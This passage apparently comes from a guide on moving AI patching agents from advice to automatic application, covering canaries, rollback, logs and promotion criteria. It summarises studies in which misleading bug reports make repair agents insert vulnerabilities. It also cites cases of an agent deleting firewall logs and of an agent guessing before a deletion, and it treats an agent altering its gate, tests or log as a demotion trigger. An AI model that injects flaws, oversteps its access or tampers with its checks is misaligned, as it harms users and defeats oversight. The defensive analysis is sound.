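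The zero-touch framework's gate applies a recommendation without a person if its "confidence score" reaches 0.85. The score is not a probability but a weighted sum of four yes-or-no checks: the patch version exists (0.3), the explanation agrees with the retrieved evidence (0.4), the action is on the list (0.2) and the output has the right format (0.1). A separate rule excludes badly formatted output, so a recommendation must pass all four checks to be applied. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would admit recommendations for actions that aren't on the list.

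### Reports that mislead the agent

A patching agent reads text written by outsiders, such as bug reports, comments and files in the repository. An attacker who can file a bug report can therefore try to influence the patch. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned 150 ordinary repair tasks into 750 misleading bug reports and gave them to a repair agent running GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 or DeepSeek-R. In 51.7% of cases on average, the agent fixed the original bug but also added the weakness the report was meant to produce.

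Detection worked poorly. A language model that screened the reports before the repair classified 62.3% of them correctly. Afterward, code scanners similar to CodeQL were right 39.4% of the time on average, and a model reading the patches was right 55.4% of the time. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) had reported similar results for a different repair system, where 90% of 51 reports produced the patch the attacker wanted. The best filter on incoming reports blocked 47%, and checks on the finished patches worked in 58% of cases.

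Trad and colleagues kept only reports that had already worked on another agent, so an attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often than theirs did. Newer models may also resist such attacks better. But filing a report takes almost no effort, and an attacker who files fifty needs only one to succeed.

A human reviewer may notice that a patch for a date-formatting bug also runs a command. Without that review, the company needs stricter rules about where a patch comes from. The printing company could allow automatic patches for crashes that its own fuzzer found, and require a person to review every patch that began with an outsider's written report. Logs are also untrusted, since an attacker can put text into them by sending the server a strange request. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, advise keeping such text isolated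 from the agent's instructions. Separating the agent from the gate also helps, because a misled agent without deployment credentials can only propose a bad patch.

### A canary rollout with numbers

Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for a canary: a way to deploy a change to part of a service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a link from that judgement to the release process. When patches are applied automatically, the link has to be software that stops the rollout, because there may be nobody watching.

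Suppose the printing company has 1,000 thumbnail servers, each handling 100 uploads a minute, and 0.1% of uploads normally fail. The agent has patched the palette reader, and the patch has passed the gate. The company rolls it out in the same proportions as Microsoft's update service, which, according to *Windows Autopatch and Hotpatch*, updates a test group, then 1% of machines, then 9%, then the remaining 90%.

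| Stage | Servers patched | Observation time | Uploads handled | Normal failures | Roll back above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 minutes | 30,000 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 hours | 1,200,000 | 1,200 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 24 hours, counted hourly | 6,000,000 an hour | 6,000 an hour | 7,200 an hour |

The company rolls back a patch as soon as the count passes the limit. It also does so if the slowest 5% of uploads take 200 milliseconds longer than on unpatched servers, or if two patched servers restart unexpectedly.

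The first stage has a loose limit, twice the normal number of failures, because a count as small as 30 varies a lot by chance. If failures were independent, a harmless patch would exceed 60 less than once in 100,000 rollouts. The second stage handles 40 times as many uploads, so a 20% margin is enough. Real failures come in bursts, for example when a network link drops, and with a fixed limit the company would wrongly attribute them to the patch. It can avoid this by comparing the patched servers with an equal number of unpatched ones over the same minutes. It should restart both groups together, because a freshly started server is often slower. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide to a widely used deployment tool, recommends watching latency, errors and saturation (how close a machine is to its limits), and adjusting the thresholds with experience.

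The same rollout treats different faults very differently:

| Fault in the patch | What the measures show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One upload in 100 fails | 11 failures a minute on 10 servers, not 1 | Rollback after about six minutes |
| Every thumbnail takes 300 ms longer | A clear jump in latency | Rollback in stage 1 |
| The library rejects pictures with a full palette, one upload in 2,000 | About 45 failures in stage 1, which is allowed; 15 a minute in stage 2, not 10 | Rollback about an hour and a half into stage 2, if the company counts rejected pictures |
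| Memory slowly fills up over three days | Little in the first day | Servers fail after the watch has ended |
| Thumbnails have the wrong colours | Nothing, since every upload succeeds | Live until a customer complains |
| Animated pictures are still open to attack | Nothing | Live until someone attacks or finds the gap |

A patch with the `>= 256` mistake rejects full-palette pictures, and the server may tell the customer that the file is damaged. Many monitoring systems record this as a customer error and leave it out of the failure count. In that case the patch would reach every server and reject about 72,000 pictures a day.

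A canary can't be expected to catch the problems in the bottom three rows. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that a small first group is large enough to show a fivefold rise in crashes or a 200-millisecond jump in latency, but too small to reveal subtle changes. The navigation app Waze estimated that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. That estimate covers ordinary software changes, where attackers are rarely looking for what the change missed.

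The company can add checks for the silent faults to the canary. It can send copies of some uploads to both a patched and an unpatched server and compare the thumbnails, which would expose the wrong colours. It can also run the PoC and its variants against one patched server isolated from customers. This would find the remaining hole only if a person or program had thought to include a variant that uses an animated picture.

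The first two stages take two and a half hours. With a 0.1% daily chance of a $2 million loss, that delay has an expected cost of about $210, less than one $500 review, so the canary is cheap enough to keep even for urgent patches. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists skipping steps in an emergency among the common mistakes, as well as deploying again before anyone has seen how the last change behaves. An agent that produces ten patches in a morning is especially likely to make the second mistake. If two patches overlap on the same servers, the company can't tell which one caused a failure.

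### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The best-known case of a fast, wide rollout is CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024, which crashed millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). It updated the detection rules of CrowdStrike's Falcon security software, which runs inside the core of Windows and receives such updates frequently. No AI agent was involved.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch. The definition of one type of rule listed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never tried to read it. A new rule on 19 July required a specific 21st value, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

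The rule had passed CrowdStrike's automatic validator, which also assumed 21 values. A patching pipeline has the same weakness if a model's mistaken assumption affects both the patch and its test. The rule type had also passed a stress test and worked in several earlier deployments, so its good record did not reveal the flaw.

CrowdStrike did not release the update in stages. The program crashed as soon as Windows next sent it the relevant kind of event, so a canary release to a small share of machines would very probably have caught the fault. A 1% canary would still have crashed 10,000 of every million machines, which is a reason to start with the company's own machines.

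A corrected file was ready within about an hour and 20 minutes, according to the times in *Post-mortem · Deploy / operator error*, an unsigned study page, but it couldn't help machines that no longer started. Technicians had to repair many of these one at a time, and CrowdStrike counted about 99% of its Windows sensors back online only on 29 July, ten days later. The company now sends new rules to a canary and then to successively larger groups, waiting after each, and lets customers choose where and when the updates arrive. It also added a check on the length of the list.

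### Rollback, and changes that nobody can undo

Stopping a rollout doesn't reverse it. In Windows Autopatch, pausing an update keeps it from reaching more devices but doesn't remove it from those that already have it, according to a Microsoft notice in *More control for Windows Autopatch updates*. Microsoft's *Windows updates API overview* describes rules that can trigger the pause automatically, for example when devices start rolling back by themselves. The printing company has to decide in advance that the patched servers will return to the old version if a limit is crossed.

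The company should also rehearse the rollback with the same credentials that the gate will use. The rehearsal has to include a server that won't start, because CrowdStrike's customers had to recover machines in that state and a rollback command sent over the network would not have worked. The company should also time the rollback. If the canary detects a fault in six minutes but the rollback takes 40, the rollback accounts for most of the outage.

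Unlike reversing an ordinary change, reversing a security patch reopens a vulnerability. If the fix is public, attackers may already have studied it. The rollback plan should therefore include a way to block attacks while people work on a better fix.

Some changes can't be cleanly rolled back. A patch might correct how the company stores passwords by converting every record to a new format. The old program can't read the new records, so reinstalling it would lock everybody out. Restoring a snapshot of the database would bring back the old records but lose every order placed since the snapshot. After the first two canary stages, that would be two and a half hours of orders. Developers can split such a change into a release that reads both formats, a conversion that keeps the old records, and a later step that deletes them. An agent might apply the first step without approval, but a person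 should approve the deletion.

Publishing a release is also irreversible in practice. The image library's maintainers can withdraw a bad version, but they can't remove it from the machines that installed it or undo what an attacker has learned by comparing the fix with the old code. Emailing customers and destroying encryption keys are other examples. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning to an earlier checkpoint and taking a compensating action, where one exists, for every effect that has already happened. A refund compensates for a wrong charge, for example, but no action compensates for showing one customer another's photos.

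### Temporary mitigations while the fix waits

The company can often block an attack without repairing the code, for example by switching off the palette format or by adding a firewall rule that rejects any picture declaring more than 256 colours. AWS describes such switches, called feature flags, which turn off part of a program without rolling back the release. An agent can apply such a mitigation automatically and leave the code fix for a reviewer, who has less reason to hurry because the attack is already blocked.

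Mitigations also cost money, and the company can compare that cost with the risk. If leaving a flaw open carries a 0.1% daily chance of a $2 million loss, the expected loss is $2,000 a day. Switching off the format is worthwhile if the lost orders and complaints cost less than that. If the daily chance is 0.01%, the limit is $200 a day, and a popular format should probably stay on.

A mitigation that is easy to undo can still be wrong. The models in the zero-touch study did worst on network-level mitigations and workarounds, the two categories that most resemble these changes. A firewall rule that identifies palette images by file extension would miss a renamed file, and one that is too broad could block every upload. Like a patch, a mitigation therefore needs testing with the PoC, a few legitimate images and a canary deployment. *SENTINEL-RL* also tests mitigations on a simulated copy of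 the network to catch mistakes such as quarantining the only working DNS server.

Ideally, people write the common mitigations in advance, so that the agent only has to choose one and switch it on. The printing company could prepare one switch for each picture format. Each mitigation should have an owner and a review date, because a temporary rule that nobody remembers may later break a legitimate feature. On that date, the owner should get an alert but the rule should stay in place, because a rule that expires automatically may reopen a flaw whose fix is still in the queue.

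### A log, and a switch back to advisory mode

When nobody approved a patch, the log is the only way to find out why it went live. For each patch, the log should include the report or crash that started the work, the exact change, the results of each check, the rule on the list that allowed it, the canary's measurements, and the state of the system before and after. The opinion piece in TechRadar recommends time-stamping every command so that responders don't have to ask the agent to reconstruct events from memory. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed and had not checked its assumptions. That may be true, but a model generates such an explanation after the fact, and the explanation may not describe what produced the command.

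The log should also record refusals. Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, tested a system that checks and records changes to security policy. In one scenario it correctly refused a request from an unauthenticated source but kept no record of the attempt. Without that record, a company could miss an attacker repeatedly testing its gate. The agent must not have permission to alter or delete the log, and the gate should refuse to deploy anything when it can't write to the log.

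The switch that returns the agent to advisory mode has to work outside the agent, by revoking the gate's credentials, because a model may not follow an instruction to stop. The company should also decide in advance what happens to work in progress, such as whether to hold or reverse a rollout that has reached 10% of the servers. Patches that are already live everywhere stay live, so the on-call engineer needs a list of recent ones.

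Software can also throw the switch. The printing company might set it to do so after two rollbacks in a day, after any change outside the list, or when the canary's measurements stop arriving. The last condition is needed because a crashed monitoring system reports no failures, and a carelessly written rule would treat that as a sign that the patch is healthy.

### What the trials of these systems have tested

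Most published evidence on how all these safeguards work together comes from test systems. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 22 systems that use language models to run or repair online services. Fourteen gave advice, six could investigate but not make changes, and only two could make changes on their own. One was evaluated in a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents, and the other on interactive benchmarks. Neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in live use. Such comparisons are possible, since the survey cites a fifteen-month one for Narya, an older system that takes a limited set of preventive actions.

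The zero-touch study comes closest to automatic patching. Over four weeks, its system processed the 350 findings on 42 machines. It marked 122 for automatic action, but its safety checks blocked 25 of those, and it applied fixes for the other 97. Four fixes were rolled back because of connection timeouts and a dependency conflict, and none caused an outage. The median time from scan to verified fix was 9.7 minutes.

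All of the automatic changes went to staging and container environments, and critical live services still required a person, so the absence of outages is weak evidence about a system that customers use all day. Even in the environments tested, no outages in 97 changes is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and four rollbacks with a rate anywhere from 1% to 10%. Each fix was also observed for only ten minutes. In the printing company's rollout, the rejected pictures became visible only after hundreds of thousands of uploads, far more than a staging system is likely to receive in ten minutes. A final rescan confirmed that the scanner no longer reported the flaw. This is reasonable evidence for an official update, but a scanner has no entry for a flaw that an agent has just found in the company's own code. The study did not test deliberate attacks on the system.

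Habibi and Leon-Garcia injected faults into a real cluster of four machines. When they deployed a faulty version of a program, their system chose to return to the previous version in all ten runs. The standard automatic scaler, which reacts to processor load, either started more copies of the faulty program or did nothing. The result supports a gate with a short list of actions, but they ran the experiments in approval mode, with a script approving every request that passed the gate. They did not test the automatic modes or canary releases. Automatic rollback also covered only two of the four actions, and it checked whether programs were running, so it would miss a program that ran but returned wrong answers.

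Agbedo and Qu compared their system with a scripted human procedure in 36 scenarios, and scored both from 0 to 1 on record-keeping and recovery. Their system averaged 0.972 and the scripted procedure 0.720. The comparison used scripts instead of operators and simulations instead of firewalls, and the scoring rules differed between the two sides, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of automation over people. The rollback results are more useful, though only four scenarios included a timed rollback. Their system finished within the 60-second limit in three of them, and the scripts in one. In the fourth, a simulated firewall responded slowly and the rollback took two minutes. A gate can detect such a delay but can't speed up third-party equipment, and a real firewall may respond in ways that the simulation left out.

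## Moving from advice to automatic application in stages

Published trials can't show how an agent will behave on a particular organisation's code, so the organisation has to collect that evidence itself. Most guidance recommends doing so in stages, starting with an agent that only gives advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends giving an agent more access and independence step by step, and taking some back after failures. Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published it in May 2026. Eric Doerr, chief product officer at the security vendor Tenable, gave TechNadu similar advice: keep a person in the loop by default and automate more when the customer is ready.

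The company has good reasons to start with advice. It doesn't yet know how often the agent is wrong on its code, because the 20% to 40% error rate that researchers found came from other code and checks. The checks also improve with use. If an engineer rejects a suggested patch because it refuses pictures with a full palette, she can add such a picture to the tests, and every later patch has to handle it. Finally, a wrong suggestion might waste half an hour of an engineer's time, while the same patch on live servers could turn customers away for days.

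### From replay to one class of automatic changes

| Stage | What the agent does | What the company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Patches old flaws without seeing the real fixes | How often patches that pass the checks are wrong |
| Shadow mode | Patches new flaws while engineers write their own fixes, and applies nothing | Whether it copes with current code and real reports |
| Advisory mode | Shows engineers a diagnosis and a suggested patch | Which suggestions they use, and what is wrong with the rest |
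| Approval mode | Prepares complete, tested patches | What reviewers catch and how long they take |
| Bounded autonomous mode, one class | Applies one kind of patch, which an engineer reads afterwards | Whether the gate, canary and rollback work on real changes |
| Wider classes | Repeats the approval and bounded stages for each new class | Whether the next class is as safe as the first |

The company should set up its records before the first stage. *AI-driven Software Development* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) treats logging, permission limits and human approval as prerequisites for using agents in real development work.

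Replay, the test on past flaws described earlier, is quick but covers only flaws that somebody found and fixed. Shadow mode adds current flaws. The system decides what it would do, and the company compares that decision with what its people did. Engineers shouldn't see the system's patch until they have finished their own, because otherwise the comparison partly measures how much the system influenced them. Two correct patches can look quite different, so someone has to judge the disagreements. Shadow mode duplicates work, and a few weeks of it is probably enough.

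Shadow mode is useful again during approval mode, when the gate can record which patches it would have applied while people still make the decisions. Each time a reviewer rejects one of those patches, the company learns about a mistake that would have reached its servers. By the end of this stage, it has a record of how the gate handles the same decision it is about to automate.

Zhao and colleagues recommend starting automatic application with a class of patches that is frequent, reversible and automatically testable. The printing company might choose bounds checks of up to 20 lines in its thumbnail code, only for crashes its own fuzzer found. At first, an engineer would read every patch within a few days of its going live, and later perhaps one in five.

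An agent's success in one stage is limited evidence that it is ready for the next. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that analytical skill doesn't establish that an agent can safely act alone. In an example from the six agencies, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. In advisory mode, it would only have suggested deleting them, and someone could have questioned the suggestion.

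The paper on continuous authorization also proposes a strict test for when a company is widening an agent's authority. Any change that allows even one consequential action the old rules would have refused counts as widening it and requires fresh evidence. Under that test, raising the printing company's limit from 20 lines to 40 and adding another server to the list are both promotions.

### Published criteria for promotion

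Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, propose four tiers for agents that help to build and release software. The agent first only recommends. It then acts with approval, then acts alone within narrow limits, such as rolling back a canary that serves up to 20% of traffic, and finally acts alone more widely, with continuous auditing and an off-switch. To move up, it needs:

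1. 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations;
2. 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions;
3. 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments.

The paper also recommends replaying at least 100 past incidents. Its case study is weak support for these numbers because the results are simulated and inconsistent. People overrode the agent 12.6% of the time according to the table and 14.3% according to the text. If overrides count as disagreements, neither figure meets the 90% criterion.

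Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, designed a scheme for banks and other regulated firms. The level of oversight depends on what the code affects, so a change to loan approvals gets much closer review than one to an internal log. A firm can loosen oversight after 20 clean deployments in a row with no anomalies, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5% of changes and the compliance team agrees. Oversight tightens immediately after an anomaly or security incident, or when regulations or the scope of the code change. Kang has no data from live use of the scheme.

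Zhao and colleagues' path for service operations gives no numerical thresholds. It returns the system to shadow mode when its unsupported actions increase or the coverage of the monitoring data changes, and keeps it there until new replay and canary results justify letting it act again. If the printing company replaces its monitoring software, for example, the agent is the same and nothing has gone wrong, but its old record is less informative because the gate now uses different measurements to evaluate patches. Kang's scheme also responds to some changes in conditions, but none like this one. Zhao and colleagues' rule is the safer model for security patches because a failed fix often causes no anomaly until someone exploits the vulnerability.

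*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent one skill at a time. The share of outputs that people correct has to be below a ceiling and lower than it was three measurement periods earlier, and a person must authorise the promotion. The rule would work better without the required decline. Taken literally, it could never promote an agent that had needed no corrections from the start, because that agent's rate can't fall below zero.

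The most used criteria come from Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that reviews and merges some code changes without a human reviewer. Many of these changes come from an agent that follows written instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code. Each set of instructions has its own record and qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days, people rarely reverted or rejected them, and there were enough of them to judge. By default, RADAR can merge only changes that a risk model ranks among the safest 20%. For instructions with a strong record, the limit rises to the safest 50%. Daily caps also start low and can rise to 2,000 changes.

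RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes had one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. This comparison is biased in RADAR's favour because RADAR selects low-risk changes and leaves the dangerous ones to people. The results show that a company can apply per-task criteria at a large scale, but they are weak evidence about security patches. RADAR's AI reviewer lists "defensive programming additions" among the safe kinds of change. The patch that broke PHP's `range()` function was a defensive addition, and the reviewer would have accepted it unless it detected the lost behaviour.

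### How much a clean record proves

A short track record leaves a wide range of possible error rates. For each criterion, the table shows the lowest passing score and the true rates that fit it at the 95% confidence level.

| Criterion | Lowest passing record | True rate could be |
|---|---|---|
| 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 26 right | About 70% to 95% right |
| 90% agreement over 50 actions | 45 agreed | About 79% to 96% agreement |
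| 95% success over 100 deployments | 95 succeeded | About 89% to 98% success |
| No violations in 100 deployments | 0 violations | Up to about 3% violations |
| 20 clean deployments in a row | 0 failures | Up to about 14% failures |

An agent that is right only 75% of the time would still get at least 26 of 30 right about one time in ten, and one that is right 90% of the time would miss that target nearly one time in five. These error rates are tolerable for moving from advice to approval, since a person still reads every patch. They are much less tolerable for the move to automatic application, where an agent could pass with a true failure rate of 11%.

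For a stricter test, the company would need 149 cases in a row without a failure to say with 95% confidence that the agent's true failure rate is below 2%. If an agent fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 2% failure rate, that chance first drops below 5% when *n* is 149.

In the earlier cost example, 2% was low enough for skipping review to pay at any risk of attack, if reviewers would have stopped half of the bad patches. Other targets need these numbers of cases:

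| Failure rate to rule out | Cases with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Requiring a perfect record also holds back good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, a quarter of the 2% target, has less than a 50% chance of completing 149 cases without a failure, but about a 79% chance of completing 313 cases with at most two. The company has to choose the column before testing starts. If it keeps extending the test until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

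At four patches a week in a class, collecting 149 cases takes about 37 weeks and collecting 313 takes a year and a half. Each case must be a different flaw, as in the replay test.

All these figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong patches, 149 approvals in a row rule out only failure rates above about 4%, not 2%. Agreement with reviewers is an even weaker criterion, because it rises when reviewers miss more wrong patches. In the earlier example, 120 of the 785 patches that passed the checks were wrong. Reviewers who caught half of those would reject 60 patches, or about 8%, so the agent would meet Baqar and colleagues' 90% agreement threshold even though 15% of its patches were wrong. Reviewers who caught only a quarter would reject about 4%, which also satisfies Kang's limit on rejections.

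To address this problem, Weber and Taneja recommend periodically putting patches known to be wrong into the review queue and counting how often reviewers catch them. The gate must block these seeded patches from merging even if a reviewer approves them. If reviewers reject 3% of the agent's real patches but catch only 30% of the seeded ones, then probably about 10% of the real patches were wrong, and about 7% were wrong but approved. This estimate assumes that the seeded patches are as hard to judge as the real ones and that reviewers reject only bad patches. Six wrong patches from the company's replay test are a good first set to seed, because the agent made those mistakes itself.

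### Separate records for each class and model

An agent's overall record can hide a high failure rate on a dangerous class of patches. Suppose the agent has written 190 bounds checks, all correct, and ten patches to the rules about who may see which photos, four of them wrong. Overall, 98% of its patches are correct, but 40% of those that could do the most harm are wrong.

A class of patches should be narrow enough that the same checks work for every patch in it. It can be defined by the kind of flaw, the part of the code, the kind of change and the source of the report. The source matters because an outsider can write a misleading bug report.

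Some classes will take too long to collect enough cases. A company that fixes 12 permission flaws a year would need more than 12 years to reach 149. Those patches should stay in approval mode, and reviewing 12 a year takes little work.

A record can also go out of date. *Soei* (2026), which describes a way to record the evidence behind coding agents' work, proposes granting autonomy separately for each class of task and withdrawing it when a measure crosses its limit, for example after a model upgrade makes the results worse. The paper on continuous authorization also doesn't assume that old observations still apply. A new model may be better on average and still make new mistakes in one class, and a change to the agent's instructions, tools or checks can have the same effect.

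New models arrive every few months, so few agents would act alone if every upgrade required another 37 weeks of approvals. Instead, the company can run the new model on the same flaws that the old one patched and compare the results. At the $2 to $3 per attempt that 1Password paid, 149 of these replays would cost roughly $300 to $450 in computing. People would also need to judge any patch that behaves differently from the accepted one. If the results are at least as good, a few weeks in approval mode are a reasonable last check.

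The company should also record the model that wrote each patch, not just the product, because a product can use more than one model. CodeMender, for example, can switch to another model when the first one blocks a request.

### What to record

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, lists evidence to keep before giving an agent more autonomy. This includes agreement with people, overrides, incidents, cost, and how stable the results are across teams and conditions. It sets no thresholds, because they depend on the field. For a patching agent, a few measures matter most, and each can look better than it should.

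| Measure | What a bad value suggests | Why a good value can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides, when people reject or rewrite a patch | The agent's patches are often wrong or unsuitable | Reviewers may have stopped reading |
| Reverted patches | Patches visibly break things | Nobody reverts a failed fix that looks healthy |
| Reopened flaws | Patches leave the root cause in place | Nobody may have tested the flaw again |
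| Review time | Patches are hard to judge | A falling time can mean practice or skimming |
| Regressions | The tests miss normal behaviour | Rarely used features can take months to fail |
| Refusals, when the agent declines to patch | The class is too hard for it | An agent that refuses nothing may be guessing |

The last measure also affects how to interpret the others. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can appear more accurate by attempting only easy cases, so the company should report how many flaws were eligible as well as how many the agent patched. Refusing to patch a hard flaw is still the right decision, and a score that penalizes refusals encourages bad patches.

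Reverts are easy to count, which may be why they appear in so many schemes. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that engineers reverted AI-generated changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones. But before those changes merged, reviewers had raised 1.92 times as many blocking objections as they did for human changes, and builds had failed about 1.3 times as often. The low revert rate therefore reflects the work of both the agent and its reviewers, so it isn't evidence that the reviewers are unnecessary.

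The company needs to search for reopened flaws, because most failed fixes show no obvious signs. It could attack its merged patches again after one month and after six, using the strongest model available at the time. A stronger model may find a way around a patch that held up on the first day. These tests would also show how many failed fixes the company had been counting as successes.

### When to withdraw authority

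Most schemes make promotion slow and demotion fast. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and agents, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. With two-week cycles, the three promotions take at least 32 weeks. Demotion is immediate after a critical error, after two cycles in a row above the error limit, or when the team no longer has the capacity to check the work. Any team member can trigger it without formal approval. This last rule suits patching, because an engineer who notices a problem at night shouldn't need a manager's signature to stop the next patch.

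The printing company could use two levels of demotion. These events would send the whole agent back to advisory mode:

- it tries to change the gate, the tests or the log;
- a patch exposes customers' data, or leaves open a flaw that an attacker then uses;
- a rollback fails.

These would send one class back to approval mode:

- the number of wrong patches in a month passes a limit;
- reviewers miss most of the seeded patches, so the class's record is no longer reliable;
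- the model, the checks or the monitoring changes, until replay gives a good result;
- nobody has had time to read the patches that went live.

The monthly limit should allow for chance, or the agent will keep switching between modes. Suppose the company applies 40 patches a month in one class and accepts a 2% error rate. If the limit is three wrong patches, an agent whose error rate is still 2% would reach it in about 5% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the error rate rose to 10%, the agent would have a 78% chance of reaching the limit within a month. Weber and Taneja also base demotion on a rate, for the same reason.

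Problems in several classes at once probably share a cause, such as a bad model update or a broken test machine. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running large networks, includes a circuit breaker for this case, which returns the entire system to advisory mode if the overall failure rate spikes.

After a demotion, someone should reread the live patches in that class, back to the last point at which the record was reliable. Promoting the class again requires new evidence and a new decision by a person. Cases from before the failure shouldn't count towards the 149.

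### Objections to working in stages

One objection is that the stages can stall indefinitely, because a cautious manager can always ask for another month of data and reasonably cite the numbers above. Evidence from use suggests that people more often move on to greater autonomy. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that a Brazilian software company built for its own developers. In one mode the developer confirms every file edit and shell command, and in the other the agent works with few interruptions. Developers typically started with confirmations and moved to the autonomous mode as they gained confidence, at their own pace and without being told to. The paper gives no numbers and doesn't report whether errors rose afterwards, so it shows that trust grew with use but not that the agent was reliable enough to justify that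 trust.

Anthropic's data on its Claude Code agent show a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users switching from approving each step to stepping in when something went wrong. Another possibility is that people who distrusted the agent stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

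Informal promotion to automatic application is at least as likely as a stall, and it leaves no record of why anyone thought it was safe. A company can guard against both by writing the criteria in advance and setting a date for each decision. If there isn't enough evidence by that date, the manager must either name what is missing or decide to keep the class in approval mode permanently.

The second objection is that approvals become a formality and prove nothing. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides strong evidence for this. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests to run a command or make a change. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so an experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The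 refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the approvals with its classifier, so it had a reason to make people look bad. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to protect. The classifier looks for dangerous commands, not for patches that leave a flaw open. Even so, a company that treats approvals as evidence that patches are correct should expect to be misled.

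The same data suggest a partial remedy. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, but only 3% of single requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but a few substantial decisions probably get more attention than hundreds of small ones. A reviewer should therefore see one finished patch with its evidence instead of a prompt for every file the agent edits. The promotion decision can then rest on replay results, seeded patches, and patches that the gate would have applied but reviewers rejected, none of which requires assuming that an approved patch was correct.

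Waiting for 149 cases delays only the agent's authority to apply patches without asking, not the patches themselves. In approval mode, an engineer can still read an urgent patch within hours, and the earlier cost comparison favoured this over skipping review at most of the plausible risk levels. The company can also block an attack on the first day with a mitigation prepared in advance.

The company can install a supplier's official updates automatically after a short trial of its own rollout and rollback procedures. This needs much less evidence than automatically applying patches that the agent writes itself, which go through the full sequence of stages.

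Moving in stages delays fixes when many urgent flaws arrive together and reviewers can't read every patch the same day. A company that expects this should start building a track record now for the classes of patch it would most want to automate in an emergency. During the emergency, it could apply a patch from an unproven class and have an engineer read it soon afterwards, provided the change is reversible. One named person should make this decision separately for each patch, and the class should return to approval mode afterwards.

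## Where law, contract or setting limits the choice

The printing company can decide when an agent may change its thumbnail code, but the volunteers who maintain the image library decide what goes into the library. If the company also sold an app in the EU, handled card payments or ran factory machines, outside rules would limit its choice further.

### Open-source projects

Many open-source projects have recently written rules for AI-assisted patches. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 such policies, most of them from GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects. They found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. About two-thirds of the policies require close human involvement, such as testing the change and being able to explain it, and only three allow full automation.

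Only 245 of the 2,000 projects had a policy that the researchers could find, and these numbers contradict the common impression that open source is turning against AI. Hackaday's *Godot's New Contributing Policy Adds Barriers For AI Slop* (2026), for example, concludes that projects are increasingly banning the tools. Where there is no written rule, a submitter should ask before sending an agent's work.

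The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires an assistant that finds a bug to try to reproduce it, write a fix, confirm that the fix works and list anything it couldn't test. The document requires the fix on the grounds that a model able to find a bug can nearly always repair it. The assistant then gives the result to a person and "must never send anything itself". Only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to contribute the code, and that person takes full responsibility for the patch. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rules grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting and shipped with Linux 7.0.

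The compiler project LLVM bans agents that act in its spaces without human approval, and the ban covers vulnerability reports as well as code. The only exception is a bot that uses a language model to help maintain build files. The project council approved it after a public proposal. This arrangement resembles the list of permitted changes described earlier, except that here the maintainers wrote the list.

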